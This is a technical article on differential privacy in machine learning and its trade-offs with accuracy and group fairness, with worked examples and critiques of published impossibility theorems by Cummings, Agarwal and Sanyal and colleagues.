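# Privacy, accuracy and group disparity in differentially private machine learning: the theoretical bounds and their limits

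## Privacy guarantee, accuracy and group gap: what each one measures

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much a published result, such as a statistic or a trained model, can depend on any one person's record. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced it in 2006, after people had repeatedly been identified from supposedly anonymous data. In 1997, for instance, the graduate student Latanya Sweeney identified the governor of Massachusetts in medical records released without names by matching sex, postcode and date of birth against a voter list. Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2024) recount this history in *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* and list Apple, Google and the US Census among DP's current users.

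Machine learning has the same problem, because an attacker can sometimes work out whether a particular person was in a model's training data just by querying the model. DP guards against this by adding random noise, which lowers accuracy. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, credit Bagdasaryan and colleagues with showing in 2019 that the usual private training method lowers accuracy more for smaller groups. Anyone training such a model therefore has to watch the strength of the guarantee, the overall accuracy and the gap between groups, which can mean several things.

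### What ε allows

DP compares what a procedure does on two neighbouring datasets, meaning datasets that differ in one person. Some authors let neighbours differ by adding or removing a record; others keep the size fixed and swap one record for another. A randomised procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if, for every pair of neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

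Pure DP has δ = 0, while approximate DP allows a small positive δ. A procedure that picks one of n people at random and publishes that person's whole record satisfies approximate DP with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, so practitioners keep δ well below 1/n.

Under pure DP, if an attacker knows everyone else's record and wants to know whether Anna is in the data, seeing the output multiplies the attacker's odds that she is by at most e^ε.

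| ε | Odds grow by at most | A 50% suspicion becomes at most | A 1% suspicion becomes at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 times | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.72 times | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 148 times | 99.3% | 60.0% |

At ε = 0.1 the attacker can learn almost nothing, while at ε = 5 the guarantee no longer rules out the attacker becoming nearly certain. These are upper bounds, and an actual release often changes the attacker's odds by less, as Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022) point out in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*.

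If the attacker already knows that Anna took part and wants her diagnosis, the limit is weaker. Changing "Anna, ill" to "Anna, healthy" means removing one record and adding another, so under the add-or-remove convention the attacker's odds can change by a factor of up to e^(2ε), which is 7.4 at ε = 1. In *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds*, Pathiraja and Reiter (2026) use this bound to choose ε. An agency that will tolerate at most a doubling of the odds needs ε ≤ ½ ln 2, or about 0.35. They note that the literature recommends ε below 1 but that practitioners often use higher values. *To share or not to share* (2023) puts typical values between 0.1 and 10. The convention also matters when comparing theorems, since ε = 1 under one can be ε = 2 under the other.

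Two properties make DP convenient to build with. Privacy losses add up, so a release at ε₁ followed by one at ε₂ has a total privacy loss of at most ε₁ + ε₂. Further computation on the output cannot weaken the guarantee unless it uses the original data again.

### From one person to a group

The definition covers one person at a time, but it implies something about several. Suppose D and D′ differ in r records. Change the records one by one, which gives a chain of datasets D = D₀, D₁, …, Dᵣ = D′ where each is a neighbour of the next. Pure DP allows a factor of e^ε at every link, so

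Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^(2ε) · Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] ≤ … ≤ e^(rε) · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

Group privacy limits how much the probability of any output can change when several people's records are replaced. At ε = 0.1, it changes by a factor of at most 2.72 for ten people and at most 22,026 for a hundred. The bound for a hundred people is too loose to give useful protection, but the bound for ten is tight enough to constrain a learner. If a small group has ten members in the data, a learner that satisfies pure differential privacy must behave much the same whether their records are real or made up.

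Approximate DP also gives a group privacy guarantee, but for datasets that differ in r records, δ grows to δ(e^(rε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). With ε = 1, δ = 0.00001 and r = 10, this is about 0.13, which is no longer a negligible chance of failure. An argument that relies on group privacy can therefore work for pure DP but fail for approximate DP.

### Adding noise to a number

The amount of noise depends on sensitivity, written Δ: the furthest that one person can move the quantity about to be released. A headcount has Δ = 1. The Gaussian mechanism computes the true value, adds a draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and releases the sum. For a list of numbers it adds an independent draw to each, and Δ is the straight-line distance that one person can move the whole list. The classical choice is

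σ = Δ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε,

which gives σ = 4.84 for a headcount at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. The proof behind this formula covers only ε up to 1. Balle and Wang replaced it in 2018 with an exact condition for any ε:

Φ(Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) − e^ε · Φ(−Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) ≤ δ,

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below t. Solving it gives σ = 3.73 at ε = 1 and roughly 0.9 at ε = 5, so the classical formula is somewhat wasteful.

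A bank wants to publish the default rates of two groups of customers, with 5,000 people in group A and 50 in group B. The group sizes are public, and half of each group defaulted. The bank adds the same noise (σ = 4.84) to each group's count of defaulters and divides by the group's size. The typical error in the rate is 4.84/5,000, or 0.1 percentage points, for group A and 4.84/50, or 9.7 percentage points, for group B.

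Privacy noise grows faster than ordinary sampling error as a group gets smaller, because it is inversely proportional to the group's size, while sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of that size. Sampling error here is 0.7 points for group A and 7.1 points for group B. Privacy noise adds little to the error for A, the large group, but is the main source of error for B, the small one. It exceeds sampling error in groups of fewer than about 94 people.

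Unlike in a table of counts, groups in a model share parameters, so group size is only one of the factors that determine which groups lose accuracy.

### Adding noise to a model

The most direct way to train privately is output perturbation, which trains the model normally and then adds noise to its parameters before release. Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate (2009) analysed this method in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* for models such as logistic regression. Training minimises the average loss over n records plus a penalty, with weight Λ, on large parameters. The hard part is bounding the sensitivity, which is how far the trained parameters can move when one record is swapped. They assume that every input has length at most 1 and that the loss is convex with slope at most 1. Swapping one record then changes the slope of the training objective by at most 2/n. The penalty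 makes the objective curve upwards at a rate of at least Λ, so its minimum can shift by at most 2/(nΛ). Adding noise whose density falls off exponentially with its length, at rate nΛε/2, therefore gives pure DP.

With 10,000 records, Λ = 0.01 and ε = 1, one person can move the parameters by at most 0.02. If the model has 20 parameters, the noise vector has an average length of 0.4, which is tolerable when the parameter vector can be up to about 12 long. With 1,000 parameters, the average length is 20, so the noise is longer than the parameter vector can be. Gaussian noise for the same sensitivity and number of parameters, at δ = 0.00001, would have a length of about 3. The usual reason for accepting a positive δ is that the length of the noise then grows with the square root of the number of parameters instead of with the number itself.

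Neural networks break the sensitivity argument, because their loss is not convex and nobody has a useful general bound on how far one record can move the final parameters. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, control each person's influence during training instead. Their method, DP-SGD, repeats the following steps:

1. Pick a random batch, including each example with a small probability q.
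2. Compute each example's gradient separately, that is, the direction and size of the parameter change which that example calls for.
3. Clip: shorten any gradient longer than a threshold C to length C. With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). A gradient of length 0.5 stays as it is.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, and divide by the expected batch size.
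5. Take a step with this noisy average, and record the privacy spent.

Clipping makes the sensitivity known, since no example can contribute more than C. The bookkeeping in step 5 matters a great deal because training takes thousands of steps and each one adds to the privacy loss. For 10,000 steps with q = 0.01, σ = 4 and δ = 0.00001, the best earlier method of adding up the losses gave ε ≈ 9.34, while Abadi and colleagues' accounting gave 1.26 for the same training run. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, lists the clipping threshold, noise level, learning rate, batch size and even the activation function among the settings that can strongly affect a DP-SGD model's accuracy.

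### Four ways to measure a gap

Group fairness measures compare some statistic of a model's predictions across groups. Suppose a lender's model approves people it expects to repay.

| | Group A (1,000 people) | Group B (100 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay: approved / refused | 450 / 50 | 30 / 10 |
| Would default: approved / refused | 50 / 450 | 18 / 42 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 72% |
| Share approved | 50% | 48% |
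| True positive rate (repayers approved) | 90% | 75% |
| False positive rate (defaulters approved) | 10% | 30% |

The accuracy difference is 18 points. Demographic parity requires equal approval rates, which differ by 2 points. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, which differ by 15 points. Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, which differ by 20 points. A common convention, which Demelius and colleagues follow, is to report the larger of the two gaps for equalized odds. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equal opportunity and equalized odds.

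So this model is nearly fair or badly unfair depending on the measure. Demographic parity differs from the other measures because it ignores who would repay. A perfect model would approve 50% of group A and 40% of group B, a demographic parity gap of 10 points, which is five times the gap of this rather poor model. A perfect model does satisfy equalized odds, which was part of the motivation for that measure, as *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) explains.

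### The gap a private model has and the gap privacy added

A private model's group gap matters when deciding whether to deploy it. The effect of privacy on fairness is the added gap, which is the private model's gap minus that of its non-private counterpart. The literature often conflates the two. Demelius and colleagues trained the same networks with ordinary training and with DP-SGD at ε = 5, and their results show how much the two gaps can differ. The figures are accuracy differences in percentage points.

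| Dataset and groups | Non-private gap | Private gap | Added gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (predicting income; men and women) | 11.26 | 11.96 | 0.70 |
| CelebA (labelling faces male or female; with and without glasses) | 5.41 | 9.10 | 3.69 |
| MNIST (reading digits; 2s, and 8s made artificially rare) | 8.83 | 33.35 | 24.52 |

The private Adult model has a larger group gap than the private CelebA model, but nearly all of Adult's gap was already present without added noise. Privacy added five times as much to the gap on CelebA as on Adult.

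The added gap also depends on the choice of private model. The private models in the table reuse training settings that suited the non-private ones. When Demelius and colleagues tuned the settings for private training, overall accuracy on MNIST rose from 89.8% to 91.9%, but the private model's gap also rose, to 36.3 points.

An added gap can also be negative, which is not always an improvement. Suppose a non-private model is right for 90% of group A and 80% of group B, and its private version is right for 81% and 79%. The gap has shrunk from 10 points to 2, but both groups are worse off. When a gap shrinks because the better-served group does worse, it is called levelling down.

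On Compas, a dataset for predicting whether people will be re-arrested, DP-SGD reduced the demographic parity gap, the difference between how often the model predicted re-arrest for men and for women, from 26 points to 5. Accuracy also fell from 65% to 55%, close to the roughly 52% that predicting "no re-arrest" for everyone would have scored. The model had moved most of the way to giving everyone the same answer. The difference in accuracy between men and women grew from 4.9 to 11.5 points, as one would expect, since "no re-arrest" is correct for about 61% of the women in the data and 50% of the men. With settings tuned for private training, accuracy recovered to 65% and the demographic parity gap rose to 27 points.

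A model that gives everyone the same answer has a gap of zero on demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds. It is also perfectly private, because it ignores the data. Privacy and these kinds of fairness can therefore conflict only when the model must also be more accurate than a constant answer.

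## The proof that no always-fair, purely private learner beats a constant answer

Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues (2019) claimed in *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness* that, in some cases, no learner that satisfies pure DP can beat a constant answer while making both false positive rates and false negative rates exactly equal across groups, even if it knows the true distribution of people perfectly. Later authors usually cite a stronger form of the claim, that no learner satisfying pure DP and equal opportunity can be more accurate than a constant classifier.

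The claim is stronger because the learner is given the exact distribution, including what share of the population is of each kind. An ordinary learner can be unfair because it was trained on an unlucky sample, but a shortage of data cannot explain this learner's failure.

The definition of DP needs a small change here, because the "dataset" is now a whole distribution. Two distributions D and D′ count as neighbours if their total variation distance is at most some small σ:

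½ · Σ |D(z) − D′(z)| ≤ σ,

where the sum runs over every kind of person z. If 40% of people repay their loans in one population and 41% in another, and the two are otherwise alike, the distance is 0.01. Swapping one record in a dataset of 1,000 changes the shares by a distance of 0.001, so σ = 0.001 corresponds roughly to the usual definition with 1,000 people.

### The error in the original proof

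Cummings and colleagues started with a classifier h that satisfies equal opportunity on a distribution D, and built a neighbouring distribution D′ on which h was supposed to violate it. Under pure DP, a learner that sometimes outputs h on D must sometimes output it on D′ too, where it would be unfair.

The original proof wrongly treats h as unfair on D′. It gives the two groups' true positive rates on D′ as ¼ − τ and ¼ + τ, where τ is a small shift, but Agarwal's *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning* points out that both rates equal 1. Agarwal attributes the error to a mistake with conditional probabilities. For example, if 24% of the population are members of group 0 who would repay, and h approves all of them, then approved repayers from group 0 make up 24% of the population. But the true positive rate is the share of group 0's repayers whom h approves, which is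 100%.

Agarwal saw no way to fix the construction but thought the claim was true, and proved a stronger one. If a learner accepts any distribution as input, satisfies pure DP for some finite ε, and is certain to output a classifier that is approximately fair on that distribution, then it outputs only constant classifiers. The theorem covers demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds. It holds at both ε = 0.1 and ε = 100, which suggests that the result doesn't depend on the amount of noise.

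### The repaired proof

A chain of neighbouring distributions connects any two distributions D and D′, however different. Each distribution in the chain mixes in a little more of D′ than the one before. The distance between D and D′ is at most 1, so with σ = 0.001 a thousand steps are enough.

Now suppose the learner outputs h with positive probability on D. If it never output h on the next distribution in the chain, pure DP would require

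0 < Pr[M(D) = h] ≤ e^ε · 0 = 0,

which is impossible. So h has positive probability on the next distribution, and on the one after that, all the way to D′. Any classifier that the learner can output on one distribution, it can output on every distribution. Since the learner promises never to output an unfair classifier, h must be fair on every distribution there is.

It remains to show that only constant classifiers are that fair. Suppose h is not constant, so that it treats some two people differently. If they belong to different groups, we have the pair we want. If they belong to the same group, pick anyone from the other group: h must treat that person differently from one of the first two. Either way there is someone in group 0, with features x₁, and someone in group 1, with features x₂, whom h treats differently. Say it refuses the first and approves the second (the opposite case works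 the same way). Then build this population, where η is a small positive number:

| Group and features | Would repay? | Share of population | Decision of h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, x₁ | Yes | ½ − η | Refuse |
| Group 0, x₁ | No | η | Refuse |
| Group 1, x₂ | No | ½ − η | Approve |
| Group 1, x₂ | Yes | η | Approve |

The classifier h refuses everyone in group 0, nearly all of whom would repay, and approves everyone in group 1, nearly all of whom would default. The approval rate, true positive rate and false positive rate are therefore all 0% in group 0 and 100% in group 1. These are the largest possible gaps, so the proof still holds if the learner is allowed a gap of 10 points, or even 99. The η terms only ensure that every rate is defined. *Trade-Offs between Fairness, Interpretability, and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Agarwal, 2020) uses a version of the proof with just two kinds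 of people, in which nobody in group 1 would repay, so that group has no true positive rate.

If fairness instead means similar accuracy across groups, no purely private learner of this kind can guarantee it on every distribution, not even one that ignores the data. In the population above, h classifies a fraction 2η of each group correctly, so its accuracy gap is zero. But if everyone repays, h is wrong about all of group 0 and right about all of group 1. Constant classifiers also have an accuracy gap on some distributions. If one group always repays and the other always defaults, "approve everyone" is right about all of the first group and wrong about all of the second.

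The proof also assumes that a classifier gives each kind of person a fixed answer. A lender could instead decide at random, approving promising applicants with probability 55% and everyone else with probability 45%. The gap between groups in approval rates, true positive rates or false positive rates then cannot exceed 10 points, whatever the population. Where half of the applicants would repay, this rule can be up to 55% accurate, against 50% for a constant answer. Randomized classifiers are therefore a loophole in the approximate version of the theorem, although not a very useful one.

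### Fair in every run

The chain argument shows that h has nonzero probability on D′, but the guaranteed probability can be tiny. Suppose the learner always outputs h on a dataset of 1,000 records. If all of the records change, group privacy at ε = 1 guarantees only that the learner still outputs h with probability at least e^(−1000), or about 5 × 10^(−435). Under the theorem's definition, a learner that fails to be fair even this rarely counts as unfair.

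A small example shows what a purely private learner can do if we forgive such failures. A lender has records of 1,000 past customers:

| Group and income | Repaid | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| A, steady | 360 | 40 |
| A, irregular | 40 | 360 |
| B, steady | 90 | 10 |
| B, irregular | 10 | 90 |

The rule "approve people with a steady income" is right for 90% of people, while either constant answer is right for 50%. The rule also satisfies equalized odds exactly, with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups.

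A learner can find this rule privately with the exponential mechanism, which picks an option at random, with higher-scoring options more likely to be picked. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (Watson, 2026) gives the probability of an option as proportional to exp(εu/(2Δu)), where u is its score and Δu is the sensitivity of the scores. If the score is minus the number of mistakes, then Δu = 1. With two groups and two kinds of income, there are 16 possible rules. The steady-income rule makes 100 mistakes. The next-best rules make 180 each, and one of them refuses everyone in group B. At ε = 1, that rule is e^(−40) times (about 4 × 10^(−18) times) as likely to be picked as the steady-income rule.

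So this learner satisfies pure DP, and on this dataset it is accurate and fair except with probability below 10^(−17). It does not contradict the theorem, because it gives each of the 16 rules a positive probability on every dataset.

The chance of failure stops being negligible when group B is small or ε is low. If group B has 20 members instead of 200, in the same proportions, the learner is more likely to pick some other rule. Every likely alternative treats group B differently from group A and violates equalized odds.

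| Members of group B | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | below 10^(−17) | 3.6% |
| 20 | 3.6% | 64% |

I trust this table more than the theorem as a picture of how privacy hurts a small group, even though it describes one invented lender. The theorem's conclusion is the same in all four cells. Sanyal, Hu and Yang (2022), in *How unfair is private learning?*, similarly criticize the impossibility result for not showing how unfairness grows as privacy gets stricter, or how it depends on the data.

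The lender's most accurate rule happened to be fair. When the most accurate rule is unfair, the learner has to consider fairness as well as accuracy in its choice. *The Cost of a Reductions Approach to Private Fair Optimization* (2019) includes a purely private sampling algorithm for such problems.

A learner that sees only a sample, as real learners do, cannot guarantee fairness in every run unless it outputs only constants, even with no privacy requirement. Almost any sample could be unrepresentative. The lender's 1,000 records could, with tiny probability, have come from a population almost exactly like the four-row one in the proof. A learner that must be fair with certainty, whatever the population, has to allow for that possibility. The privacy assumption therefore matters to the proof only if the learner has full access to the distribution or fairness is measured on the training data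 itself.

In the other half of their paper, Cummings and colleagues relaxed the requirement that the learner be fair in every run. They proved that there is a private PAC learner that is approximately fair with high probability, and they gave an efficient algorithm with the same properties that keeps its accuracy. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct" and means that, given enough examples, the learner will probably return a classifier whose error is close to the best available.) They also gave up exact equality, but Agarwal's theorem shows that under pure DP this would not have been enough without also giving up fairness in every run.

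### Fair on every distribution

The theorem also assumes that the learner must be fair whatever the population looks like. Suppose our lender knows from published research that steady incomes are equally common among people who repay in both groups. Then the rule "approve people with a steady income" satisfies equal opportunity in every population the lender considers possible. The lender can adopt this rule without looking at any customer records, so it is perfectly private, and the rule beats a constant answer wherever income predicts repayment well enough.

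That case is extreme because the lender already has the information it needs. Agarwal leaves open whether some version of the impossibility holds when the possible distributions only have to satisfy some "niceness properties". The 2020 thesis says that reasonably fair and private algorithms may well exist for particular applications.

Some distributions, on the other hand, defeat every fair classifier without any help from privacy. Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2021), in *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints*, give an example with four kinds of people, which I have put in terms of loans:

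| Group and feature | Share of population | Chance of repaying |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0, x = 0 | 37.5% | 45% |
| Group 0, x = 1 | 12.5% | 75% |
| Group 1, x = 0 | 25% | 75% |
| Group 1, x = 1 | 25% | 80% |

Approving everyone is right 65% of the time. Refusing only the people in the top row raises accuracy to 68.75%, but 64% of group 0's repayers are in that row, so group 0's true positive rate falls to 36% while group 1's stays at 100%. To restore equal opportunity, the lender would have to refuse 64% of group 1's repayers as well. That would lose at least 17 points of accuracy, when refusing the top row gained less than 4. Approving more of group 0 instead would undo the gain. In this example, no classifier that satisfies equal opportunity, whether private or not, is more than 65% accurate.

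This can happen only when the features leave the outcome uncertain. If the features determine who repays, a perfect classifier exists and automatically satisfies equal opportunity. In Agarwal's theorem, adding pure DP means that a learner guaranteed to be fair on all data must give a constant answer on all data, including data like the first lender's, where an accurate and fair rule exists.

### What changes when δ is positive

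The proof fails at its first step under approximate DP. If the learner never outputs h on one distribution, it can still output h on a neighbouring distribution with probability as high as e^ε · 0 + δ = δ, and this probability can keep growing along the chain.

In fact, it is possible to build an always-fair private learner that does better than a constant. Fix a rule in advance, such as "approve people with a steady income". Count how many records would have to change before the rule's gap on the data exceeded 10 points, and call this number k. One person can change k by at most 1. The learner outputs the rule with a probability that depends only on k, and otherwise refuses everyone. When k = 0 the rule is already unfair on the data, so its probability must be zero. As k goes up, the probability may rise as fast as (ε, δ)-DP allows. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 the fastest schedule is:

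| k | Probability of outputting the rule |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.001% |
| 5 | 0.09% |
| 10 | 12.8% |
| 12 | 76.0% |
| 15 | 98.8% |
| 23 or more | 100% |

Under pure DP every entry in the table would be zero, because zero multiplied by e is still zero. With a δ of one in 100,000, the probability of outputting the rule can rise from zero to one over 23 record changes. If the lender had ten times as many customers in the same proportions, more than 80 records would have to change before a 10-point gap in equalized odds appeared, so the learner would output the rule every time. It would be 90% accurate on the lender's data, and it would never output a rule with a gap larger than 10 points on any dataset. This is a toy learner that considers only one rule, but it is enough to show that the theorem does not extend to approximate DP.

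Later papers do not always state that the 2019 result applies only to pure DP. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) summarises it as showing that a good classifier cannot achieve both DP and exact equal opportunity, with no mention of δ. By contrast, *Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens* (2021) explains that algorithms combining approximate DP with equalized odds do not contradict the result.

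The impossibility result therefore has no direct consequences for someone training a model with DP-SGD, where δ is positive. It is no reason to expect a large gap between groups, or to excuse one. If a lender's private model rejects most creditworthy applicants from a small group, the lender should examine the group's size, the value of ε and the training settings before attributing the rejections to the theorem.

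The proof also shows that a learner loses pure DP if it measures its noisy model's group gap on the training data and draws new noise whenever the gap is too large. This would happen, for instance, if such a check were added to the method of Chaudhuri and colleagues, which adds exponential noise to a trained model. Anyone who sees the released model knows that it passed the check, and can rule out every dataset on which it would have failed. Running the check on separate public data avoids the problem because it doesn't use the private records again. Under approximate DP, the check can use the private data, as in the toy learner, but the privacy accounting has to include it.

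Fairness can still involve a trade-off under approximate DP. For data with many rare subgroups, Sanyal and colleagues prove lower bounds on the accuracy gap that allow a positive δ.

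## The lower bound for data with many rare subgroups

In many datasets, a few kinds of case appear thousands of times and many others appear only once or twice. If you split the 160,000 training photographs in CelebA by all 40 yes-or-no attributes, such as blond hair or eyeglasses, many combinations contain a single photograph. To get such a case right, a learner may have to rely on one record, and DP limits how much any one record can affect what is learned.

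Sanyal and colleagues derive their lower bounds on the accuracy gap from this conflict. In the cases their theorems cover, even a learner with no privacy would have a larger gap than the bounds guarantee. The theorems therefore support much less than *On the Fairness Impacts of Private Ensembles Models* (2023) claims when it cites the result as proof that no private learner can be accurate on minority groups when the data has a long tail.

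### The long-tailed population

The model divides the population into large and rare subpopulations. The large ones each make up 1/k of the population and together account for a share 1 − p. The remaining share p is spread evenly over N rare subpopulations. The learner receives m records, and N and m grow together so that N/m tends to a constant c. Each rare subpopulation therefore appears p/c times in the data on average.

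All members of a subpopulation have the same correct label. Each subpopulation's label is drawn independently from a known prior, so knowing one subpopulation's label does not help predict another's. ‖F‖∞ denotes the highest prior probability of any label. It is 0.5 if there are two equally likely labels and 0.1 if there are ten.

The paper's own example has m = N = 100,000, k = 10 and p = 0.2, with two labels:

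| | Large subpopulations | Rare subpopulations |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 8 | 100,000 |
| Share of the population, each | 10% | 0.0002% |
| Share of the population, together | 80% | 20% |
| Expected records, each | 10,000 | 0.2 |

The gap in this section is the error rate on the rare subpopulations minus the error rate on the whole population. Since the rare subpopulations make up a fraction p of the whole, this equals (1 − p) times the difference between the error rates on the rare and large subpopulations.

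### What a private learner can do with a few records

The core of the argument is Lemma 1, which follows from group privacy. Consider two datasets that differ only in the labels of one subpopulation's ℓ records, which are all "yes" in the first dataset and all "no" in the second. Let a be the probability that the learner correctly answers "yes" on the first dataset, and b the probability that it correctly answers "no" on the second.

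The datasets differ in ℓ records, so under pure DP the learner must still answer "yes" on the second dataset with probability at least e^(−ℓε) · a. That answer is now wrong, which leaves

b ≤ 1 − e^(−ℓε) · a.

If ℓ is at most (log 2)/ε, then e^(−ℓε) is at least ½, and a and b cannot both be above ⅔. The same holds for any two labels, so the learner gets at most one label right with probability above ⅔. The true label is some other label with probability at least 1 − ‖F‖∞, and then the learner errs with probability at least ⅓. Its overall probability of error on this subpopulation is therefore at least (1 − ‖F‖∞)/3.

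At ε = 0.1 the lemma covers subpopulations that appear up to six times, and at ε = 0.01 up to 69 times. Because δ grows along the chain of datasets, under approximate DP the lemma also requires ℓ to be at most log(1/(2δ)), which is about 10 for δ = 0.00001.

For two equally likely labels, the same inequality gives a stronger lower bound on the error rate, which Sanyal and colleagues do not use. The inequality also holds with a and b swapped, and adding the two versions shows that the learner errs with probability at least 1/(1 + e^(ℓε)). When the lemma's bound is one sixth, this one is at least one third.

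| Records of the subpopulation | Least error at ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 47.5% | 26.9% | 0.03% |
| 5 | 37.8% | 0.7% | about 0 |
| 20 | 11.9% | about 0 | about 0 |

The top row does not depend on privacy, because no learner can know the label of a subpopulation that is absent from the data. In the rows below it, the effect of privacy fades quickly as ε or the number of records increases, and at ε = 1, five records are nearly enough to remove it.

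### From Lemma 1 to a gap between groups

A learner that guesses by flipping a coin has no gap, so Sanyal and colleagues have to assume some accuracy. They assume the learner errs with probability at most p₁ on every subpopulation that appears more than s₀ times, where s₀ is the largest number of records that Lemma 1 covers.

Theorem 2 then follows by counting. As the sample grows, every large subpopulation appears more than s₀ times, so the learner's error there is at most p₁. Let γ₀ be the share of rare subpopulations that appear at most s₀ times. Lemma 1 applies to all of these, so the gap is at least

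(1 − p) · [γ₀ · (1 − ‖F‖∞)/3 − p₁].

In the example at ε = 0.1, almost all rare subpopulations appear six times or fewer. If p₁ is close to zero, the lower bound is 0.8 × 0.5/3, or 13.3 percentage points.

The formula above follows the detailed version in the paper's Appendix A.2. The main text's version omits the p₁ term and cannot be right, because it implies a gap of at least 13.3 points for the coin-flipping learner, which satisfies the accuracy assumption with p₁ = 0.5 and has a gap of zero.

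The accuracy assumption also needs to be narrowed. At ε = 0.1 it applies to any subpopulation with seven records, but the sharper form of Lemma 1 shows that every purely private learner errs at least 33% of the time on those. With p₁ that large, the floor is below zero and the theorem guarantees nothing. The proof of the lower bound only requires the learner to be accurate on the large subpopulations, which have thousands of records. If the assumption covers only those, p₁ can be tiny and the floor of 13.3 points still holds.

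The conclusion of Theorem 1 is that, for ε below 1.11 and δ below 0.01, there are populations on which the learner's overall error is under 2.5% while its gap is at least 50 points. But the theorem assumes a learner that never errs on a subpopulation with two or more records, and no such private learner exists. Switching the labels on two records would have to change the learner's probability of answering "yes" from one to zero. Group privacy rules that out at these values of ε and δ, because if the probability is zero on one dataset, it can be at most about 4% on the other.

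### An example, and what happens when ε is tiny

Sanyal and colleagues illustrate the theorems with a simple private learner. It flips each record's label with probability η, then assigns each subpopulation the majority label among its records after flipping, and guesses for any subpopulation absent from the data. This satisfies pure DP with ε = log((1 − η)/η), so a flip rate of 0.475 corresponds to ε = 0.1. They calculate that, at this rate, the learner errs at least 35% of the time on subpopulations with fewer than five records and at most 5% of the time on those with more than 6,000.

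Working out the votes directly, with ties broken at random, gives a sharper contrast. The error rate is at least 46% for subpopulations with one to four records, and about 3 in 10 million for a large subpopulation with 10,000. Repeating the calculation for other values of ε gives this table:

| ε | Error, rare | Error, large | Error, overall | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00008 | 50.0% | 49.8% | 49.9% | 0.1 |
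| 0.001 | 50.0% | 48.0% | 48.4% | 1.6 |
| 0.01 | 50.0% | 30.9% | 34.7% | 15.3 |
| 0.1 | 49.5% | 0.0% | 9.9% | 39.6 |
| 1 | 45.8% | 0.0% | 9.2% | 36.6 |
| No privacy | 40.9% | 0.0% | 8.2% | 32.7 |

The gap rises and then falls as privacy gets looser. At the top of the table, the learner guesses on every subpopulation. Between ε = 0.001 and 0.1, it learns the large subpopulations but not the rare ones, so the gap widens. After that, only accuracy on the rare subpopulations can still improve, so the gap narrows.

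Theorem 3 describes the top of this table, where the gap is small because of levelling down. It applies when

ε = log 2 / (α√m + m(2 − 3p)/(2k(1 − p)))

for some positive α. In the example, the second term of the denominator is 8,750, so ε has to be below 0.693/8,750, or about 0.00008. This is roughly where (log 2)/ε reaches the number of records in a large subpopulation, so that Lemma 1 starts to cover the majority as well. Typical values of ε in practice are more than a thousand times higher.

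Theorem 3 also guarantees very little fairness. With two equally likely labels and p = 0.2, its upper limit on the gap never drops below 67 points, however small ε is. The sharper form of Lemma 1 gives a tighter limit. At ε = 0.00008, it implies that any purely private learner errs at least 31% of the time on a subpopulation with 10,000 records. If the learner does no worse than guessing on the rare subpopulations, its gap is at most about 15 points.

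The label-flipping learner is already that inaccurate on the large subpopulations at ε = 0.01, because flipping every label is an inefficient way to achieve privacy. Theorem 3 concerns the point at which even the best private learner must be inaccurate on the majority.

### How much of the gap privacy causes

The last row of the table shows a learner without privacy. It correctly labels every subpopulation in its data but still has a gap of 32.7 points, because 82% of the rare subpopulations never appear there. Privacy at ε = 0.1 adds only 6.9 points to that gap.

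Sanyal and colleagues do not separate these two causes, so the comparison that follows is this reference's own calculation. The number of times that a rare subpopulation appears follows a Poisson distribution with mean p/c, and the chance that it never appears is e^(−p/c). Theorem 2 assumes that p/c is at most 1. At least e^(−1), or 36.8%, of the rare subpopulations are therefore absent from the data, and any learner errs on these with probability at least 1 − ‖F‖∞. If its error on the large subpopulations is at most p₁, as before, then even without privacy its gap is at least

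(1 − p) · [0.368 · (1 − ‖F‖∞) − p₁].

Theorem 2's lower bound has the same form as the gap that missing data causes for a non-private learner, but with γ₀/3 in place of 0.368. Since γ₀ is a share and cannot exceed 1, γ₀/3 is at most 1/3, so the bound is always lower than that gap. In the example, Theorem 2 guarantees a gap of at least 13.3 points, compared with the 32.7 points caused by missing data.

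Appendix A.2 estimates γ₀ with a normal distribution, which fits poorly when the count averages one or less. At ε = 0.5 and p/c = 1, the appendix's formula gives a γ₀ of about 1.9, but γ₀ is a share and cannot exceed 1. The Poisson distribution gives 0.74.

Theorem 1 has the same problem. Its proof sets c = 10 and p to at most 0.26, so at least 97% of the rare subpopulations never appear. With p = 0.025 and ten equally likely labels, a non-private learner that is perfect on everything in its data has an overall error of 2.2% and a gap of 87.5 points, so the theorem's conclusion holds even without privacy.

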